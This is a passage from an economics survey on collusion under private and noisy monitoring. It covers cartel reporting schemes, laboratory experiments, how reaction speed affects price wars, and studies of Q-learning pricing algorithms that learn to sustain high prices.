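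Pai and colleagues' anti-folk theorem also covers private signals, but Awaya and Krishna point out that its bound is the same with and without communication, so it doesn't show how much communication helps. Communication helps only under private monitoring. When players have access to a public lottery and either see each other's actions or share a public signal, public messages do not enlarge the set of equilibrium payoffs in the usual strategies.

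Reports may also make cooperation more robust. *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication* (McLean, Obara and Postlewaite, 2023) gives conditions for a folk theorem in which players strictly prefer to follow the equilibrium. Small errors about payoffs or discount factors are much less dangerous when players have this strict preference than when a belief-free strategy keeps them exactly indifferent.

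Several cartels have relied on sales reports. *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011) recounts that two producers of lysine, an animal-feed additive, proposed dividing the world into exclusive territories, but Archer Daniels Midland persuaded the cartel to adopt sales quotas. The firms could not observe each other's prices or quantities. In the paper's model, firms report their sales truthfully and then pay one another based on the reports, an arrangement that resembles the lysine, citric acid and vitamin cartels. A firm that has sold more than its share can save money by under-reporting, so the arrangement also has to make low reports costly. According to Aoyagi and colleagues, Harrington and Skrzypacz found that such cartels went to great lengths to share sales figures and used sales between members to transfer profits. Because these cartels were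 explicit, they show how firms that are willing to talk cope with private records, but not what firms could do tacitly.

Reports can help even when a reliable shared record will arrive later. *Cheap talk, monitoring and collusion* (Spector, 2019) models firms whose sales data become public after a delay. If market shares shift unexpectedly, the firms can use immediate but unverifiable reports to reallocate sales and avoid a price war. Because the data are eventually published, the firms presumably have less to gain by lying.

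### Private records in the laboratory

Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette's 2019 experiment used the same repeated prisoner's dilemma under perfect, public and private monitoring. After each round, the game ended with probability 0.1. Under public and private monitoring, a signal about each player's choice was wrong 10 per cent of the time, and the two signals were independent. Both players saw both signals under public monitoring, while under private monitoring each saw only the signal about the other's choice.

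The players cooperated about as often under private monitoring as under perfect or public monitoring, although the theory might lead one to expect cooperation to collapse. They matched their partner's action slightly less often, but still much more often than if they had chosen independently.

The players' strategies differed more across types of monitoring than their cooperation rates did. Aoyagi and colleagues call a strategy lenient if it does not punish after a single bad signal, and forgiving if it returns to cooperation after a punishment. The most common cooperative strategies were all lenient under public and private monitoring, but none were under perfect monitoring. Players with private signals were less forgiving than players with public ones.

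Leniency fits the first half of the unravelling argument, in which a player who trusts its partner ignores a bad signal. According to the argument, partners should then exploit this leniency, but they mostly did not, perhaps because people never start out certain that a stranger will cooperate. If so, a run of bad signals is evidence against the partner, much as it is after Sekiguchi's coin toss, without anyone having to randomise deliberately.

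The evidence for belief-free play is weaker. In a simple belief-free equilibrium, players respond less to a more reliable signal, because a smaller response is enough to keep a rival indifferent. In the duopoly, raising the detection rate from 0.5 to 0.95 would lower β from 0.35 to 0.06. Aoyagi and colleagues describe an experiment on private monitoring in which Matsushima and Toyama (2013) found that players responded more strongly to accurate signals than to noisy ones, which is a natural way to treat evidence but the opposite of the equilibrium behavior.

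Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) tested whether people can use correlation between private signals. They gave some players signals whose correlation depended on the actions taken, which in theory can sustain cooperation. A control group received independent signals. Many players adopted strategies that took account of the correlation, but cooperation was no higher than in the control group, because the control group's players were more lenient.

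Pairs seem to cope with private records much better than groups. Aoyagi and colleagues also review experiments in which partners change every round, so only the threat of spreading defection can sustain cooperation. Duffy and Ochs (2009) found that players could not sustain cooperation even in groups small enough for the threat to work in theory. Later experiments found cooperation only in very small groups.

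## Whether faster reaction makes collusion easier

People who worry about pricing software often argue that algorithms detect a price cut and respond within seconds, so a firm that undercuts its rivals gains only briefly and collusion becomes easier to sustain. Sutton, Donahue and colleagues (2024), in *Competitive Implications of Pricing Algorithms Under the United States Antitrust Laws*, report that former Federal Trade Commission officials made a version of this argument, noting that faster monitoring may make some price-fixing agreements more stable.

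### The argument, premise by premise

Pricing algorithms do not always react within seconds. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected hourly prices for allergy drugs from five large American online retailers over about 18 months. Two retailers could change a price within the hour, one changed prices once a day, and two did so once a week. When a weekly retailer changed a price, the two fastest retailers took about 48 to 72 hours to respond, although one software vendor advertised reactions within 90 seconds. Brown and MacKay suggest that collecting and processing rivals' prices may account for the delay.

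The next premise, that a quick reaction shortens the time a deviator profits, depends on how customers buy. If they buy a little every day, a rival that matches a price cut within the hour leaves the deviator with at most an hour of extra sales. If a large buyer places a year's order at once, the deviator gets the whole gain before anyone can react.

Faster reaction does make collusion easier if customers buy continuously and rivals see every action exactly, as they can with posted prices. Shortening the period then raises δ and changes nothing else. But slow reaction may hardly have been an obstacle, since the duopolists could already sustain collusion with a reaction time of about six years. Even a hundred firms sharing the monopoly output would only need to react within about 20 weeks at an interest rate of 10 per cent a year, so weekly reactions would already be fast enough. Reacting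 in seconds matters more where firms give little weight to future profits, for example because the product will soon be obsolete.

### Shorter periods carry less information

When firms have to infer deviations from a noisy signal, shortening the period also reduces what they learn in each one. Suppose that cheating throughout a period shifts the signal by one standard deviation, and divide that period into n equal parts. Cheating in one part shifts that part's signal by 1/n of the original amount. If the noise accumulates like a random walk, with independent shocks adding up over time, each part has 1/n of the original variance, and its standard deviation is 1/√n of the original. The shift, measured in standard deviations, is therefore

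(1/n)/(1/√n) = 1/√n.

When periods are a hundred times shorter, a shift of one standard deviation becomes a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation. In the table, the alarm threshold stays at two standard deviations, and the false-alarm loss is calculated with the earlier formula. G is the gain from cheating for the whole of the original period, and the last three columns also cover that length of time.

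| Checks per original period | Shift (standard deviations) | d/f | False alarms | Cost of each price war | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7.0 | 0.023 | 7.4G | 0.17G |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.9 | 0.091 | 5.7G | 0.52G |
| 25 | 0.2 | 1.58 | 0.57 | 3.0G | 1.7G |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.26 | 2.3 | 1.7G | 3.8G |

When the firms check more often, each war can be milder because a firm gains less by cheating for a shorter time. But the cost of a war falls only to about a quarter of what it was, while false alarms become a hundred times as frequent. In the duopoly, L is 0.89G, so a loss of 3.8G is several times the benefit of collusion.

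The firms could set the alarm to go off only at a more extreme signal, which is stronger evidence of cheating. To get d/f back to 7 with a hundred checks, they would have to set it at about 19 standard deviations, and it would then practically never go off, even if someone cheated. Punishment would be so unlikely that even the harshest feasible one would not deter cheating.

### Reporting in batches

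If fast firms see each price as it arrives, they cannot get the same result as slow firms by adding up a hundred prices before deciding whether to punish. Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007), in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, explain why with a review that covers two periods. After a high first price, a firm knows the review will probably go well and raises its output, while after a low one it cuts output to avoid a price war. It also expects its rival to make the same corrections, so it can overproduce in the first period and leave the rival to make part of the output cut needed to avoid the war.

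*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) distinguishes three changes that are equivalent under perfect monitoring: a lower interest rate, a shorter period over which actions stay fixed, and a shorter lag before players receive accumulated information. Under imperfect monitoring, a lower interest rate still helps cooperation, but when the rate is already low, shortening the period or the lag hurts it. The remedy is to withhold the information until the review is due.

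In the example above, suppose the firms can change output in each of the hundred short periods but learn only the total at the end. Cheating in one short period gains G/100 and raises the probability of an alarm by about 0.00055, so a war costing about 18G deters it. The same war also deters longer deviations, because each additional period of cheating raises the alarm probability by more than the one before. False alarms still occur in 2.3 per cent of batches, and the total loss is 0.42G, compared with 3.8G when the firms see and respond to every short period's signal. The loss is smaller with batching because one threatened war deters cheating in all hundred periods.

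### Bad news and good news

Some signals are separate events that arrive at random times, and Pearce and colleagues found that their effect depends on what they reveal. Suppose a shared computing cluster crashes on average 0.05 times per period when every agent keeps to its quota and 0.5 times when one agent overuses it. A crash is bad news, and the agents respond by suspending cooperation. In a very short period, the probability of a crash is roughly its rate times the period's length. Shortening the period therefore reduces d and f in the same proportion, so their ratio stays close to 10 and the loss stays close to 0.11G however fast the agents act.

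Now suppose the agents see completed jobs instead, which arrive on average 3 times per period when everyone conforms and 0.3 times when someone overuses the cluster. A completed job suggests that everyone is conforming, so the agents have to treat the absence of one as the bad signal. Over a full period, the absence of any job is strong evidence of overuse, with d/f at about 15 and a loss of 0.07G. Over a hundredth of a period, there is usually no completed job whatever the agents do, so d/f falls to 1.03 and the loss rises to about 36G.

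Reporting completed jobs in batches reduces the loss here too, to about 0.37G. If the agents can still act a hundred times per period but learn about completed jobs only at the end, they suspend cooperation only when no job was completed during the whole period.

Patient agents can benefit from longer periods even with bad news, because they can wait for stronger evidence. If they hold their actions fixed for a full period and punish only after two or more crashes, d/f rises to about 75 and the loss falls to 0.014G, although the punishment has to be harsher.

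### When collusion disappears altogether

Sannikov and Skrzypacz prove that with continuous noise, collusion becomes impossible as the period between decisions shrinks towards zero. Their model is a duopoly in which firms with constant costs sell identical products and choose their outputs. The result depends on three conditions:

- information arrives continuously, without sudden events such as the crashes above;
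- firms can respond to it quickly;
- the signals depend only on total output, so they do not reveal who deviated.

Under these conditions, even the best collusive scheme earns no more than competition in the limit.

The proof compares how quickly d − f and f shrink as periods get shorter. The gain from cheating for one period is proportional to the length of the period, so d − f can shrink in the same proportion and the same punishment will still deter cheating. But f shrinks much more slowly, roughly with the square root of the length. If periods are a hundred times shorter, f falls only to about a tenth, so wars start about ten times as often. Collusion fails even though Sannikov and Skrzypacz allow punishments severe enough to hold profits at zero forever.

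Their numerical example uses the same duopoly in different units. They assume an interest rate of 10 per cent, a competitive price of 100, a monopoly price of 150, and enough noise that the average price over a year has a standard deviation of 9. A firm that raises its output from 75 to 112.5 for a year lowers the average price by 37.5, or about four standard deviations. With 100 decisions a year, the same increase for one period lowers that period's average price by only 0.42 standard deviations. Collusion can then raise profits at most 1.5 per cent above the competitive level, to about 10,150, while an equal share of the monopoly profit would be 12.5 per cent above it. Profits are also low when firms act very rarely, because each deviation lasts so long. The best period length is therefore in between.

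Sannikov and Skrzypacz simulate a market in which prices adjust gradually towards a level set by total output. An observer can tell from high-frequency prices whether the firms are producing competitive or monopoly quantities. But a firm that overproduces briefly hardly moves the price, so its rival cannot tell the deviation from noise in time to deter it.

The order in which interest rates and periods shrink also matters. Firms can approach full monopoly profits by punishing only extremely low prices if the interest rate falls towards zero while the period stays fixed, but they end up with competitive profits if the period shrinks at a fixed interest rate. Both changes push δ towards 1, so a high δ alone is little guide to whether fast firms can collude.

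Transferring profit between the firms does not restore collusion, because they cannot tell from the price which of them cheated. Suppose they take turns as monopolist, and the active firm keeps its role for longer if a low price suggests that the idle firm has cheated. The active firm then has an incentive to overproduce and lower the price itself. With a capacity limit of 150 per firm, the active firm cannot overproduce, and it can hand its revenue to the idle firm, which then has an incentive to keep the price high. The two can then share the full monopoly profit, provided they can make payments as well as take turns.

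The lysine cartel's history fits this account. According to Sannikov and Skrzypacz, the cartel first tried to maintain a target price, but the attempt failed amid accusations that Archer Daniels Midland, which was in fact overproducing, was responsible for low prices. The cartel then adopted its system of quotas and compensating sales between members, with the trade association collecting each member's output every month. Monthly figures for each company thus replaced a continuous signal of total output. Because the frequency and type of information changed at the same time, we cannot tell from this case how much each change contributed.

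Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, in *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, tested the effect of speed in the laboratory. Participants repeatedly chose outputs, saw noisy prices, and had to wait different lengths of time before changing their output. When monitoring was imperfect, flexibility no longer made collusion easier. This contradicts the simple argument that faster reaction helps collusion, but it is weaker than the theoretical result that collusion becomes impossible.

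### A limit that holds at any speed

Sannikov and Skrzypacz's result applies to a particular kind of signal, but Sugaya and Wolitzky prove a bound in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* that covers both public and private signals. The gain from deviating is at most the square root of the product δ/(1 − δ) × χ² × payoff variance, where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the average squared proportional change in the signal probabilities when a player deviates. These changes average zero under prescribed play, so χ² is also their variance, and a signal is useful for incentives only if they are often large.

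The proof starts with a single period, in which cheating is unprofitable only if the player's future profit varies enough with the signals. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the signal probabilities can lower the player's expected future profit by at most the square root of the product of χ² and the variance of future profit. That variation must eventually come from differences in the player's profit in particular periods, and discounting limits how long those differences can be postponed. Adding up these requirements over the whole game gives the bound.

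Earlier bounds were based on incentives at one moment and grew in proportion to 1/(1 − δ). Sugaya and Wolitzky's bound grows only with the square root of 1/(1 − δ) because they average incentives over the course of play. Players can make one decision especially important by letting much of the future depend on it, but then less of the future depends on their other decisions.

The bound also shows how the two effects of speed offset each other. With random-walk noise, χ² and 1 − δ are both proportional to the length of the period when periods are short, so their ratio approaches a constant. With the noise and interest rate of the numerical example above, deterring a jump from 75 to 112.5 requires profits to have a standard deviation of at least 102 when firms act 100 times a year. At still higher speeds, this minimum rises only to about 107.

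This is consistent with Sannikov and Skrzypacz, because a condition can be necessary for collusion without being sufficient. In their model, firms see only a signal of total output. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that when each player has a separate public signal, cooperation is possible if χ² is large enough relative to 1 − δ and no signal is too rare. Faster reaction does not prevent cooperation in that case, because the players can transfer profit between them instead of destroying it.

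How much information the players need is less clear. Sugaya and Wolitzky consider a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 1 each, mutual defection pays 0, and a lone defector gets 2 while the other player loses 1. When periods are very short, average payoffs of 0.9 require χ²/(1 − δ) to be at least 2, but their construction guarantees such payoffs only once the ratio reaches about 339. Between those values, the two results do not show whether such payoffs are possible.

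### Higher prices without punishment

Speed can also raise prices when no firm is trying to punish another. In Brown and MacKay's model, a slow firm knows that a faster rival will see its price and choose the most profitable response. Cutting the price is less attractive when the rival will soon cut too, so the slow firm sets a higher price than it would if both chose at the same time. The fast firm then undercuts it slightly, but also charges more than it would if both chose at the same time.

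Suppose two sellers of similar products have no costs, and each sells 100 units minus its own price plus half its rival's. If they set prices simultaneously, both charge 66.7 and earn 4,444. If a slow seller sets its price first and a fast one reacts, the slow seller charges 71.4 and earns 4,464, while the fast one charges 67.9 and earns 4,605. Both earn more, although neither rewards cooperation or punishes deviation. Brown and MacKay show that sellers who can choose their speeds prefer to differ for this reason.

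The allergy-drug prices fit this pattern. The retailer that updated its prices daily charged about 10 per cent more than the fastest retailer for the same products, and the two that updated weekly charged about 30 per cent more. With only five retailers, though, other differences between them could explain part of the gap. Using a model calibrated to these data, Brown and MacKay estimate that differences in pricing technology raise average prices by 5 per cent and profits by 10 per cent, compared with simultaneous price-setting.

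The effect can be larger if every firm can commit to a formula that responds to its rivals' prices. Brown and MacKay show that simple linear formulas can support even fully collusive prices. They exclude strategies that explicitly switch between cooperation and punishment, but a formula that follows a rival's price down can discourage price cuts in much the same way. Unlike a firm that only threatens punishment, a firm committed to a formula will respond even if responding is not worthwhile at the time.

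Brown and MacKay point out that higher competitive profits may also make conventional collusion harder, because the firms have less to lose if it breaks down. In the two-seller example, full collusion would bring each seller 5,000. If collusion broke down, the fast seller would lose 556 per period under a return to simultaneous pricing, but only 395 if it went back to reacting to the slow seller's price.

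## What learning algorithms do when rivals' actions are noisy

Folk theorems describe what players can sustain once they have a suitable strategy, but a learning algorithm must first find one by trial and error. Noise slows this search because it makes it harder to tell how the algorithm's actions affect what happens next.

### The state as a memory

Written as a formula, the Q-learning rule changes Q(s, a), the estimate for action a in state s, to

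(1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)],

where π is the profit just earned, max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate for the new state s′, and α, the learning rate, is the weight on new information.

In their version of the duopoly, Calvano and colleagues let outputs range from 70 to 105. They start the table at the profits a firm would earn if its rival always chose at random. With demand fixed at 300, the estimate for an output of 75 starts at 206,250 in every state, and the estimate for 105, the best reply available, starts at 225,750. If both firms then happen to produce 75 and earn 11,250 each, the estimate for 75 rises to about 209,170 at α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, still far below the estimate for 105.

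Early training pushes the programs towards high output, because a rival that picks its output at random does not punish a program for producing more. A program can learn that restricting output is profitable only after its rival has mostly stopped picking at random.

When the program chooses an action, the state is the only record of the past it can consult. Earlier periods affect the choice only through the estimates they have shaped. If the state contains both firms' last outputs, the program can respond to an increase by its rival. If it contains only the last price, the program must respond to a given price in the same way whether extra output or weak demand caused it. A program with a single state cannot respond to past outputs or prices, so it cannot punish a deviation.

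### Forcing a program to deviate

Two programs may charge high prices because each deters the other from undercutting, or because both have learned badly. In a 2020 study, Calvano and colleagues devised a test to distinguish these explanations. The programs set prices for two firms selling differentiated products, choosing among 15 prices that range from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. Each program sees its rival's price exactly and remembers both prices from the previous period. A session normally ends when neither program's preferred action in any state has changed for 100,000 periods, and each experiment consists of 1,000 sessions.

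The average profit gain Δ was 85 per cent with the main settings and ranged from 70 to 90 per cent across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed. It fell to 64 per cent with three firms and 56 per cent with four.

The experimenters forced one program in a trained pair to cut its price for a single period to the level that maximised its immediate profit. Both programs then followed their learned policies again. The rival responded by cutting its price, and the deviator kept its own price low even though the rival's last price had still been high. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases and lowered the deviator's total discounted profit by 3 to 4 per cent on average.

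The response to small price cuts makes it less likely that the programs were simply returning to rest after a push, as many stable systems do. When both programs had settled at a price of 1.78, the rival responded to a cut of almost any size by lowering its own price about 13 per cent, to roughly 1.54. After a small forced cut, both programs therefore went well below the forced price before recovering.

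Two controls also support the deterrence explanation. Programs without memory, which cannot punish, earned little more than the coarse price grid alone would produce. When the experimenters lowered δ to 0.35, so that future punishment counted for little, Δ fell to 16 per cent.

The learned punishments deter deviations, but carrying them out is not always a program's best reply, and the programs very rarely reached a subgame-perfect equilibrium. In about half the sessions, each program's behaviour was an exact best reply to the other's policy in the situations that normally arose, and the average loss from not playing a best reply was only 0.2 per cent of profit. Across all possible situations, including those that training seldom produced, the average loss was just under 2 per cent.

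### Hiding the rival's output

In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Calvano and colleagues switched from programs that set prices to programs that choose outputs, and added the kind of noise that Green and Porter studied. Demand is 290 or 310 with equal probability in each period, independent of past demand. The state is only the last price, so it excludes even the program's own last output. With 37 possible prices, each program's table has 555 cells, compared with 3,375 if the state included both firms' last outputs instead.

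The table shows Δ in per cent, averaged over 1,000 sessions after the programs had settled down.

| What the program remembers | Fixed demand | Demand of 290 or 310 | Demand from 250 to 350 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both outputs | 84.16 | 79.72 | 84.42 |
| Price only | 89.60 | 76.25 | 71.93 |

With demand of 290 or 310, the firms seem to do only about 3.5 points worse when outputs are hidden. But hiding outputs also makes the table smaller, and with fixed demand, where noise cannot conceal anything, the programs do about 5 points better with the smaller table. Calvano and colleagues suggest this is because random exploration covers a small table more thoroughly, or because simpler strategies are easier to coordinate.

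The paper separates the two effects by comparing how much demand shocks lower Δ in each row. The shocks lower it by 13.35 points when the programs remember only the price and by 4.44 points when they remember both outputs. The 8.91-point difference is the paper's estimate of how much imperfect monitoring lowers Δ. This difference-in-differences method assumes that the benefit of a smaller table is the same with and without shocks.

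The last column comes from a harder test with five demand levels and 27 possible outputs. The same calculation gives 17.9 points, although the figure in the paper's text is about 17. The fixed-demand figures here are identical to the earlier ones, so they probably come from programs with only 15 possible outputs, and the 17.9 points may include some effect of the larger number of outputs. Persistent shocks weaken collusion much less, with Δ at about 86 per cent when each period's demand had a correlation of 90 per cent with the last.

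If the two firms produced equal and steady amounts, they would reach a profit gain of 76 per cent at about 87 units each. The price would then be about 126, only roughly halfway between the competitive price of 100 and the monopoly price of 150. Profit gets closer to its monopoly level than price does because the first cuts in output raise profit the most.

Contrary to a remark by Calvano and colleagues, imperfect monitoring would not stop fully rational firms from colluding perfectly in their simulated market. The remark is true in many models with continuous noise. When both firms produce 75 units, the price is either 140 or 160. If one produces 20 more, the price is 120 or 140, so the deviation goes undetected half the time. Every other increase on the grid leads to a price that never occurs when both produce 75. If the firms competed forever after any price other than 140 or 160, they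 would have no false alarms and a detection rate of at least 0.5, which is enough to sustain 75 each at any δ above about 0.64.

The price carries enough information for full collusion, so the programs fell short because of limits in what they learned and remembered. Rational firms in this market would not need the price wars that Green and Porter's theory predicts, which makes the experiment a weaker test of that theory than it appears. It remains a useful benchmark for learning programs, and *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) reuses the market to compare its own remedy with imperfect monitoring as a deterrent to collusion.

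### Ending a price war without a clock

In Green and Porter's model, firms end a price war after a fixed number of periods. A program that remembers only the last price cannot count periods. If it competed after every low price, the low price in each period of the war would trigger another period, and the war would never end.

The learned policies avoid this because the punishment depends on how far the price has fallen. On average, a program's output rises smoothly as the last price falls. A large fall brings a strong response, which leaves the price low but higher than before. The next response is milder, and the price gradually recovers.

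In a constructed example, demand stays at 300 and both firms normally produce 87, which gives a price of 126. After a price below 126, each firm raises its output by a third of the shortfall. One firm deviates once, in period 1.

| Period | Deviator's output | Rival's output | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87 | 87 | 126 |
| 1 | 102 | 87 | 111 |
| 2 | 92 | 92 | 116 |
| 3 | 90.3 | 90.3 | 119.3 |
| 4 | 89.2 | 89.2 | 121.6 |

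The shortfall shrinks by a third each period. At δ = 0.95, the deviator gains 360 at first and then loses about 700 in discounted profit, so the deviation is unprofitable. The firms also must not respond too strongly, because if each raised its output by more than half the shortfall, their combined response would push the price further down every period.

When Calvano and colleagues repeated the forced-deviation test in this market, they again found punishment followed by gradual recovery. The punishment was harsher when demand was low, because the deviation then pushed the price below what weak demand alone could explain. The programs also punished after bad demand shocks when nobody had deviated, as Green and Porter's theory requires. With the larger shocks, the average policy was almost flat at high prices and sloped only at low ones, which is closer to a trigger price. However, these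 are averages over 1,000 sessions, and in the experiment on price competition the policies of individual pairs varied widely.

### How the state affects what programs can learn

*Reinforcement Learning and Collusion* (Possnig, 2024) analyses mathematically how the choice of memory affects what learning algorithms do, whereas a simulation shows only what happened with one kind of memory. The paper's programs are actor-critic learners, which can choose any output within a range. The critic estimates the value of each action, as Q-learning does. The actor then moves the policy a small step towards the action with the highest estimate, and these steps shrink over time. Small random changes to the policy let the learner explore.

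If the estimates become accurate quickly enough, the policies end up following a differential equation:

rate of change of a policy = best reply to the rival's policy − current policy.

The policies stop changing when each is a best reply to the other, which makes them an equilibrium. An equilibrium is stable if policies that start nearby return to it. Possnig proves that the programs settle at a stable equilibrium with positive probability but never at an unstable one, because random disturbances keep pushing them away from it. In the duopoly with a single state, a firm's best reply falls by only half a unit when its rival produces one more unit. Disturbances therefore die out, and the programs learn the competitive output of 100.

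Possnig compares two rules for moving both programs between the same two states, A and B, based on the market price. Under the one-recall rule, the state is A after a price below some cutoff and B after a higher price. Under the direction-switching rule, the programs switch states after a low price and stay where they are after a high one.

Direction switching can make the competitive outcome unstable. Suppose both firms produce 100 in both states until a disturbance leads one of them to produce slightly less in A than in B. Its rival now earns more in A. Because a low price ends either state, the rival produces less in A to stay there and more in B to leave. The first firm then has the same incentives, so the gap in output between the two states widens. State A can turn into collusion, and state B into a price war that ends once both firms have produced enough to bring the price down.

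Under the one-recall rule, a low price leads to state A from either state. The rival therefore has the same incentive to change its output in both states, and the gap does not widen.

Suppose that in the duopoly δ is 0.95, price shocks are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20, and the cutoff is 80. By Possnig's condition, a gap of one unit between a firm's outputs in the two states leads its rival to open a gap of about 2.8 units under direction switching. Competition is unstable whenever this response is above 1. If the standard deviation of the shocks exceeds about 47, the response stays below 1 for every common cutoff, and the programs can once again learn to compete. Noise can therefore determine which outcomes the programs can learn, as well as how much profit false alarms destroy.

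When the competitive outcome is unstable, the policies may cycle instead of settling on collusion. Possnig shows that direction switching also allows a collusive equilibrium if the price distribution is suitable and the programs are patient. He gives conditions under which this equilibrium is stable, so the programs learn it with positive probability.

Possnig's results need not conflict with the simulations, in which programs that remembered only the last price reached a Δ of 76 per cent. Programs can learn a stable competitive equilibrium, but they may learn something else. His proof that competition is the only symmetric equilibrium under one-recall applies to two states with a common cutoff, whereas the simulated programs distinguish 37 prices. The programs also explore by jumping to any output on the grid, which can move them much further from competition than small disturbances do.

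Possnig (2026), in *Monitoring, Market Primitives, and the Stability of Algorithmic Collusion*, extends the analysis to price competition and derives necessary and sufficient conditions for programs to learn the competitive equilibrium. He uses these conditions to evaluate limits on the data that algorithms receive and a requirement for competition among suppliers of pricing software. The 2024 analysis already suggests a problem with data limits, because a rule that let programs see the last price would permit both one-recall and direction switching. That price is the only market data they use.

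*How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) studies how memory affects collusion in quantity competition. Its results for noisy monitoring require patient programs with long memories, little noise, and suitable learning parameters.

### Noisy trading and sellers who do not join in

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a financial market in which informed traders use Q-learning. These traders would earn most as a group by trading cautiously, because large orders move the price against them. They cannot see one another's orders, and orders from uninformed traders add noise to the price. When this noise is small, the informed traders can learn price triggers, trading cautiously until they infer from the price that someone has traded aggressively. When the noise is large, price triggers no longer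 sustain collusion, although profits can stay high for reasons unrelated to punishment.

The programs in these experiments trained with one another, but many markets mix programs with people. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) cites a finding that only one-third of vendors of the most popular products on Amazon used pricing algorithms. A person competing against a trained program may see it as an easy target for undercutting.

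The 2020 experiment suggests that an opponent could gain little by exploiting a program that has stopped learning. A perfectly informed opponent that replaced one trained program and played differently against the other could typically gain at most 0.2 per cent, which equals the average loss. Calvano and colleagues leave open whether an opponent could exploit a program that is still learning.

A seller that ignores future profits altogether can do more damage to collusion. Suppose a third firm joins the duopoly, with demand fixed at 300, and always produces its best reply to the other two. If all three compete, each produces 75 and earns 5,625. If the two programs produce Q between them, the outsider produces (300 − Q)/2, which is also the resulting price. The programs' joint profit is then Q × (300 − Q)/2, which is highest at Q = 150, the amount they already produce when all three compete.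 They gain nothing by producing less, because the outsider replaces half of every unit they withhold and the price rises too little to make up for their lost sales.

Collusion is easier to sustain despite such an outsider when firms set prices and sell different products. Suppose three sellers have no costs, and each sells 100 units minus its own price plus a quarter of each rival's price. If all compete, they each charge 66.7 and earn 4,444. If two programs charge 81.8, the outsider maximizes its profit by raising its price to 70.5. The programs then earn about 4,600 each, which is more than they earn by competing but less than the outsider's 4,960 or so, so each program would rather be the outsider.

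### Training time, choice of learner and exploration

The most obvious objection to these experiments is how long training takes. In the experiment on price competition, programs with mid-range settings needed 850,000 periods on average to settle down. That is 97 years for a firm that changes its price every hour, and over a year and a half for one that changes it every minute. The programs start raising their prices much earlier, but Calvano and colleagues say their result for noisy markets holds only if the programs have enough time to finish learning.

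Firms could instead train their programs in a simulated market before using them. However, the survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports that collusion broke down in one study when the learned policies were carried over from training to the market. This is plausible because each pair of programs settles on prices and punishments that depend on its own history, so a program that has learned to respond to one partner may respond wrongly to another.

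The results also depend on the kind of learner. The same survey finds little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) shows that large classes of other learning algorithms converge to the competitive equilibrium in price competition. These learners do not use the large state spaces that would let them reward and punish rivals. Calvano and colleagues chose Q-learning partly because it has few parameters, each with a clear economic meaning, which makes their experiments easier to interpret but not necessarily representative of commercial software.

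The amount of exploration matters because a random action looks like a deviation to the rival. In the main experiments exploration gradually fades away, so the final policies face no such false alarms. If two programs each kept choosing at random in 10 per cent of periods, at least one would do so in 19 per cent of periods, or about one in five. Price wars in the 2020 experiment typically took five to seven periods to fade, so the programs would barely finish one before the next began. In simulations of price competition reported in the survey, Q-learning with enough exploration produced no collusion. Firms whose markets keep changing may need to keep exploring, so experiments in which exploration disappears could overstate the risk of collusion.

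Programs can cooperate even if their exploration never fades. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (Meylahn and Schäfer, 2026) studies programs that never stop exploring, so fluctuations continue indefinitely. The relative stability of the equilibria predicts what fraction of the time the programs charge prices above the competitive level. The harm to buyers therefore depends on how well high prices withstand the programs' own random choices.

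## High prices where no deviation can be seen

If a deviation changes nothing that the rival observes, the rival cannot punish it, so high prices that depend on punishment require detectable deviations. Prices can also stay high without detection, because a seller can pass up a profitable deviation for other reasons, as learning programs often do.

Calvano and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine or Spurious?*, call collusion genuine if the prospect of punishment makes the high price each seller's best choice, and spurious if a seller could earn more by undercutting but its algorithm has not learned this. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, describe a simple spurious case from a 2021 paper by Hansen, Misra and Pai. Two identical programs with no random element change their prices at the same time, so neither ever learns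 what it would earn by undercutting alone.

### Programs that learn in step

Programs that experiment independently can fall into a similar trap. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) call it spontaneous coupling and explain it with a prisoner's dilemma. Two players have $2 each and decide whether to invest it in a shared pool, which grows by a factor g and is then split equally between them. If g is 1.8, each player ends up with $3.60 if both invest and $2 if neither does. If only one invests, that player ends up with $1.80 and the other with $3.80. Refusing to invest therefore pays 20 cents more, whatever the other player does.

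Each player uses a Q-learning program with no memory of past rounds, so it has just one estimate for investing and one for refusing. It chooses at random in 10 per cent of rounds and, as usual, revises only the estimate for the action it has just taken. The programs then go through a cycle:

1. While both invest, each program's estimate for investing reflects a payoff of about $3.60 per round.
2. Random refusals earn $3.80, so the estimate for refusing creeps upwards until one program stops investing.
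3. Its partner now gets only $1.80 for investing, lowers its estimate and soon stops too.
4. Both now earn $2. Since they refuse in nearly every round, the estimate for refusing falls quickly.
5. They rarely try investing, so that estimate still reflects the rounds in which both invested. It is soon the higher of the two again, and both programs return to investing at about the same time.

The mistake comes from comparing estimates made at different times. Each program compares what refusing earns now, when neither invests, with what investing earned earlier, when both did. Because the two switch back to investing together, neither learns how poorly investing does when the other refuses.

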